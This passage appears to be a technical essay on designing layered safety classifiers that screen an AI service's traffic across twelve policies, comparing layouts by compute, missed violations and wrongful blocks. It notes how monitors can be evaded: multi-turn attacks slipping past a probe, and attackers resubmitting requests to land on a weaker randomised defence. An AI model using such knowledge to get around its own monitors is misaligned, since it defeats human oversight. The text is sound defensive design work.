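Appeals are a biased sample, since most people who are wrongly blocked won't appeal and some appeals will come from people who were rightly blocked. Appeals also provide no information about misses. The audit can detect fairly quickly when the gate is weak on a particular policy. If the gate caught only 64% of that policy's violations, the audit would find about 20 misses for it in a month instead of one or two.

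The monitoring will raise false alarms. If sixty daily checks were independent and each had a 1% false alarm rate, there would be at least one false alarm on 45% of days. With the table's trigger of six misses, chance alone would set off an alarm for some policy about once every ten months, which is tolerable.

When an alarm goes off, the engineers should first rerun the stored exchanges. If the scores differ from last time, something in the pipeline has changed, perhaps a model version or a prompt, and they can undo the change while they investigate. If the scores are the same, the traffic has changed, and they need fresh labels before they change a threshold.

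## A twelve-policy design worked through

The example service could use any of four layouts. Layout A runs all twelve expensive classifiers on every exchange. Layout B puts a separate cheap classifier in front of each expensive one. Layout C runs all twelve expensive classifiers on every exchange that one shared gate flags. Layout D has a router that sends each flagged exchange to a single expensive classifier. The service's figures are all invented, so the results show how to choose a layout but don't predict what a real company would find.

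### Four layouts and the price of each extra catch

In all four layouts, each expensive classifier wrongly flags 0.025% of harmless exchanges, which is its equal share of the allowance, and catches 89.5% of the violations it reads. Let $G$ be the share of violations that reach the right expensive classifier. If the stages err independently, the number of violations missed in a day is

$$M = 2{,}400\,(1 - 0.895\,G)$$

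$G$ is 100% for A, 98% for B, 97% for C and 93% for D.

| Layout | Units per exchange | Missed a day | Wrongful blocks a day | Extra units per extra violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: router, one classifier | 0.16 | 402 | 15 | – |
| C: shared gate, all twelve | 0.82 | 316 | 180 | 7,700 |
| B: cheap first stage per policy | 1.8 | 295 | 150 | 46,000 |
| A: all twelve on everything | 12 | 252 | 2,990 | 237,000 |

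The last column compares each layout with the one above it. For example, C uses 660,000 more units a day than D and catches 86 more violations, or one for every 7,700 units. If a unit is a quarter of the compute needed to answer an exchange, as in Anthropic's estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7,700 units would be enough for about 1,900 answers. The last 43 violations that A catches would each take as much compute as about 59,000 answers.

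Only C and D fit within the limit of 1 unit. Both resemble systems in use. Anthropic's screen for weapons requests works like C with a single policy. OpenAI's topic classifier, which according to *Exstill* (2026) screened all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models, works more like D. The router's 93% accuracy is also realistic. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that first picks the relevant policy from a tree of policies and then judges the content against that policy. Its routing accuracy was 93.1% on a test of 7,033 cases. The safety classification alone averaged 58 milliseconds, but the full process, including routing, averaged 240.

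Average compute per violation caught would make A look much better than it is. A uses about 5,600 units for each violation it catches, which is less than moving from D to C uses for each additional violation caught. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, works through a well-known medical example, a 1975 article on testing stool up to six times for signs of colon cancer. Six tests cost an average of $2,441 per cancer found, but the sixth test alone cost about $47 million for each additional cancer found. The $47 million figure assumes that every repeat independently catches 11 of 12 cancers. Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed the figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, subtitled "$47 Million that never was".

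### Options that drop out, and cheaper steps in between

Health economists often compare whole testing strategies this way. Bosmans, Coupé and colleagues compared 15 combinations of four tests, using data from 196 women, in *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections* (2017). They removed every strategy that cost more and diagnosed fewer women correctly than another strategy or a mixture of two others. Four strategies remained. From the least to the most expensive of these, the cost of one more correct diagnosis rose from about €9 to €16 to €103. Using all four tests together was the most expensive of the 15 strategies, at €17.58 per woman, and got 83% of diagnoses right. Running three tests in sequence and stopping at the first positive cost €12.72 and got 87% right.

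The same procedure rules out separate cascades for six policies, which would use 0.9 units and miss more than 1,300 violations a day. But a safety pipeline needs a different measure of success from the one Bosmans and colleagues used. They counted a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad, which was workable because 61% of the women had an infection. By that measure, a service that blocked nothing would handle about 99.76% of exchanges correctly, more than any layout that used its full allowance for wrongful blocks.

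The result also depends on which options the company considers. When Bosmans and colleagues left out one of the tests, a strategy they had previously eliminated became worth considering. Here, the company could improve D before moving to C. Suppose the router passed on 15% of traffic instead of 6%. On a two-normal curve fitted to the gate's figures, it would then pass on 99.2% of violations instead of 97%. D would use 0.25 units and miss about 357 violations a day, so each extra catch would take only 2,000 units. Moving from there to C would take about 14,000 units per extra catch. Sending each flagged exchange to the three most likely classifiers might do better still, but that depends on how often the right one is among the three.

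A company can also mix two layouts by using one on a random share of traffic and the other on the rest. Kramár and colleagues note that this can achieve any point on the straight line between them. The 0.18 units that C leaves unused would let the service run B on about 18% of traffic and catch four more violations a day. But they also warn against randomising a defence, because an attacker can resubmit a request until it gets the weaker layout.

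### Using the whole allowance for wrongful blocks

The comparison so far understates how well C can perform. If the stages err independently, C wrongly blocks only about 180 exchanges a day, well below the 2,993 allowed. The company can therefore let the twelve classifiers flag more exchanges, as in a single-policy cascade. How many more depends on how many of their false flags the gate clears first.

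| Share of the classifiers' false flags that the gate clears | False alarm rate allowed per classifier | Violations missed a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025% | 316 |
| 40% | 0.042% | 262 |
| 94%, if errors are independent | 0.42% | 114 |

The middle row, 40%, is a sensible planning figure, more cautious than the rough 61% implied by Lin and colleagues' tests. At 40%, each classifier catches 91.8% of the violations it reads. C misses ten more violations a day than A does in the first table, but uses less than a tenth of the compute. It also causes about 1,200 more wrongful blocks a day than it would at 0.025%, or 22 for each extra violation caught. Nearly six blocks in ten would be wrong, which is a good reason to offer an easy appeal.

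The same thresholds would help D, which would miss about 350 a day.

### Spending the last 0.18 units

The obvious way to use the remaining compute is to loosen the gate. If it escalated 7.5% of traffic, C would use exactly 1 unit and the gate would catch about 97.7% of violations. But it would also pass on more of the harmless exchanges that the classifiers wrongly flag, so their thresholds would have to rise slightly. If the gate's and classifiers' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of about 0.5, which produces the 40% figure, misses fall only from 262 to 255. Each additional violation caught takes about 25,000 units of compute. Majhi and colleagues also gained little from the last stage of their pipeline on familiar jailbreaks, where it received only 1.9% of the prompts.

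The audit of cleared exchanges described earlier is probably a better use. It brings the total to 0.93 units, leaving a little room for busy days. The audit prevents few misses directly, but it is valuable because it reveals a failing gate, which could cause hundreds of misses a day.

Letting the two severe policies, weapons and child safety, bypass the gate would exceed the budget. Running their classifiers on all traffic would use 2 units, and the gate and the other ten policies would bring the total to 2.7. The bypass would fit only if each of the two classifiers used 0.15 units or less. It would prevent at most 11 misses a day, since the gate loses only 12 of the 400 severe violations.

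A separate cascade would take the same amount of compute, so the company could use the whole unit to give each severe policy its own lightweight first stage. This would raise the share of severe violations that reach the right classifier from 97% to 98% and catch about four more a day.

A second threshold on the existing gate does better. Exchanges that score just below the normal threshold would go only to the two classifiers for severe violations. With 0.18 units of compute, those two could read 15% of traffic instead of 6%, and the service would catch about eight more severe violations a day. It would also wrongly block about 170 more harmless exchanges a day. To offset these, the other ten policies would have to raise their thresholds, and would miss about six more ordinary violations. If a severe violation counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the second threshold is clearly worthwhile.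 The company doesn't have enough compute for both this and the audit, so it should start with the audit and move compute to the second threshold once the gate has proved stable.

### Testing the choice

The table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the audit and starts with both layouts at the 0.042% thresholds.

| Assumption | C: units, misses a day | D: units, misses a day | Better layout |
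|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.82, 262 | 0.16, 350 | C |
| Violations ten times as common | 1.00, 2,690 | 0.18, 3,500 | C |
| Violations a tenth as common | 0.80, 26 | 0.16, 35 | D, unless the violations are severe |
| Stage errors overlap fully | 0.82, 252 | 0.16, 252 | D |
| First stage catches 85% | 0.82, 527 | 0.16, 604 | C |

**Prevalence.** When violations are ten times as common, the gate escalates about 8% of traffic, which would raise C's compute to 1.06 units. Tightening the gate slightly brings C back to the limit but leaves no compute for the audit. The company would do better to raise the limit for a while than to stop auditing. Each violation that C catches and D misses takes only about 1,000 units. When violations are a tenth as common, C still misses fewer than D, but each extra catch takes about 72,000 units.

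A tenfold range is wide but reasonable for events this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% signs of suicidal thinking. These rates measure signs of distress rather than policy violations, but they are close to the 0.02% assumed for each policy here. They also differ by up to a factor of five, so violations of the twelve policies are unlikely to be equally common.

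**Overlapping errors.** If the errors overlap fully, the gate clears none of the harmless exchanges that the classifiers wrongly flag, so the thresholds go back to 0.025%. The relevant classifier would also have missed every violation that the first stage loses. All four layouts then miss 252 violations a day, and D is the best choice because it uses the least compute.

Overlapping misses have the opposite effect on stool tests, making repetition less useful. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* suggests that the misses overlap partly because some growths rarely bleed. *Harms, benefits and costs of fecal immunochemical testing* tested how its results changed under the assumption that stool tests could never detect 74% of large growths.

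Full overlap is unlikely for D, though, because a router can send a plainly worded fraud request to the privacy classifier when the fraud classifier would have caught it. If only the gate's misses overlap and the routing mistakes remain independent, D misses about 340 and C is again the better design. The gate's misses may not overlap much either. Averaging the scores of a probe and a language model helped Cunningham and colleagues because the two differ, but those differences also mean that a probe used as a gate may clear attacks the language model would have caught.

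**A weaker gate.** Detection could easily drop to 85% when people change how they write their requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91% of short, plainly worded attacks but only 74% of those spread over several turns. C still beats D, but its misses double. The audit would reach its trigger of 31 misses in about nine days. Until the engineers repaired the gate, loosening it to 7.5% would prevent about 50 misses a day instead of seven. Moving to B would use about 3,400 units for each extra catch, compared with more than 40,000 when the gate works properly. The company should therefore consider exceeding its compute limit temporarily. OpenAI similarly uses relatively large amounts of compute for safety reasoning, where needed, when it launches a model.

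**A first stage that uses almost no compute.** Replacing the twelve low-compute classifiers with equally accurate probes would reverse the result. B would then fit within the limit and still miss 295 a day at the 0.025% thresholds, beating C on both compute and misses, even if C also used a probe as its gate. A company with access to its model's activations should therefore test a probe for each policy before it builds a shared gate.

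### What to measure first

The company would first measure the gate's escalation rate on live traffic, because that rate determines whether C fits within the compute limit. The measurement needs no labels and takes about a day. The assumed 6% may be too low. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues used escalated about 5.5% of traffic for weapons alone, and a gate that covers twelve policies might escalate far more. At 10%, C would use 1.3 units, so the company would have to choose D or a router that picks a few classifiers.

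The company should next measure what share of the expensive classifiers' false flags the gate clears, because C's misses could range from 114 to 316 a day depending on that share. It can do this by running the gate and all twelve classifiers on 100,000 exchanges. At the 0.042% thresholds, reviewers would have to read about 720 flagged exchanges. Roughly 500 of these would be harmless, enough to estimate the share cleared to within about four percentage points.

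The gate's detection rate for each policy takes longer to measure, because it requires labelled violations, including disguised and multi-turn ones. The router needs the same test before the company relies on D. A rough estimate of prevalence is enough at first, as long as the company rechecks it before deciding that C catches too few extra violations to justify using it.
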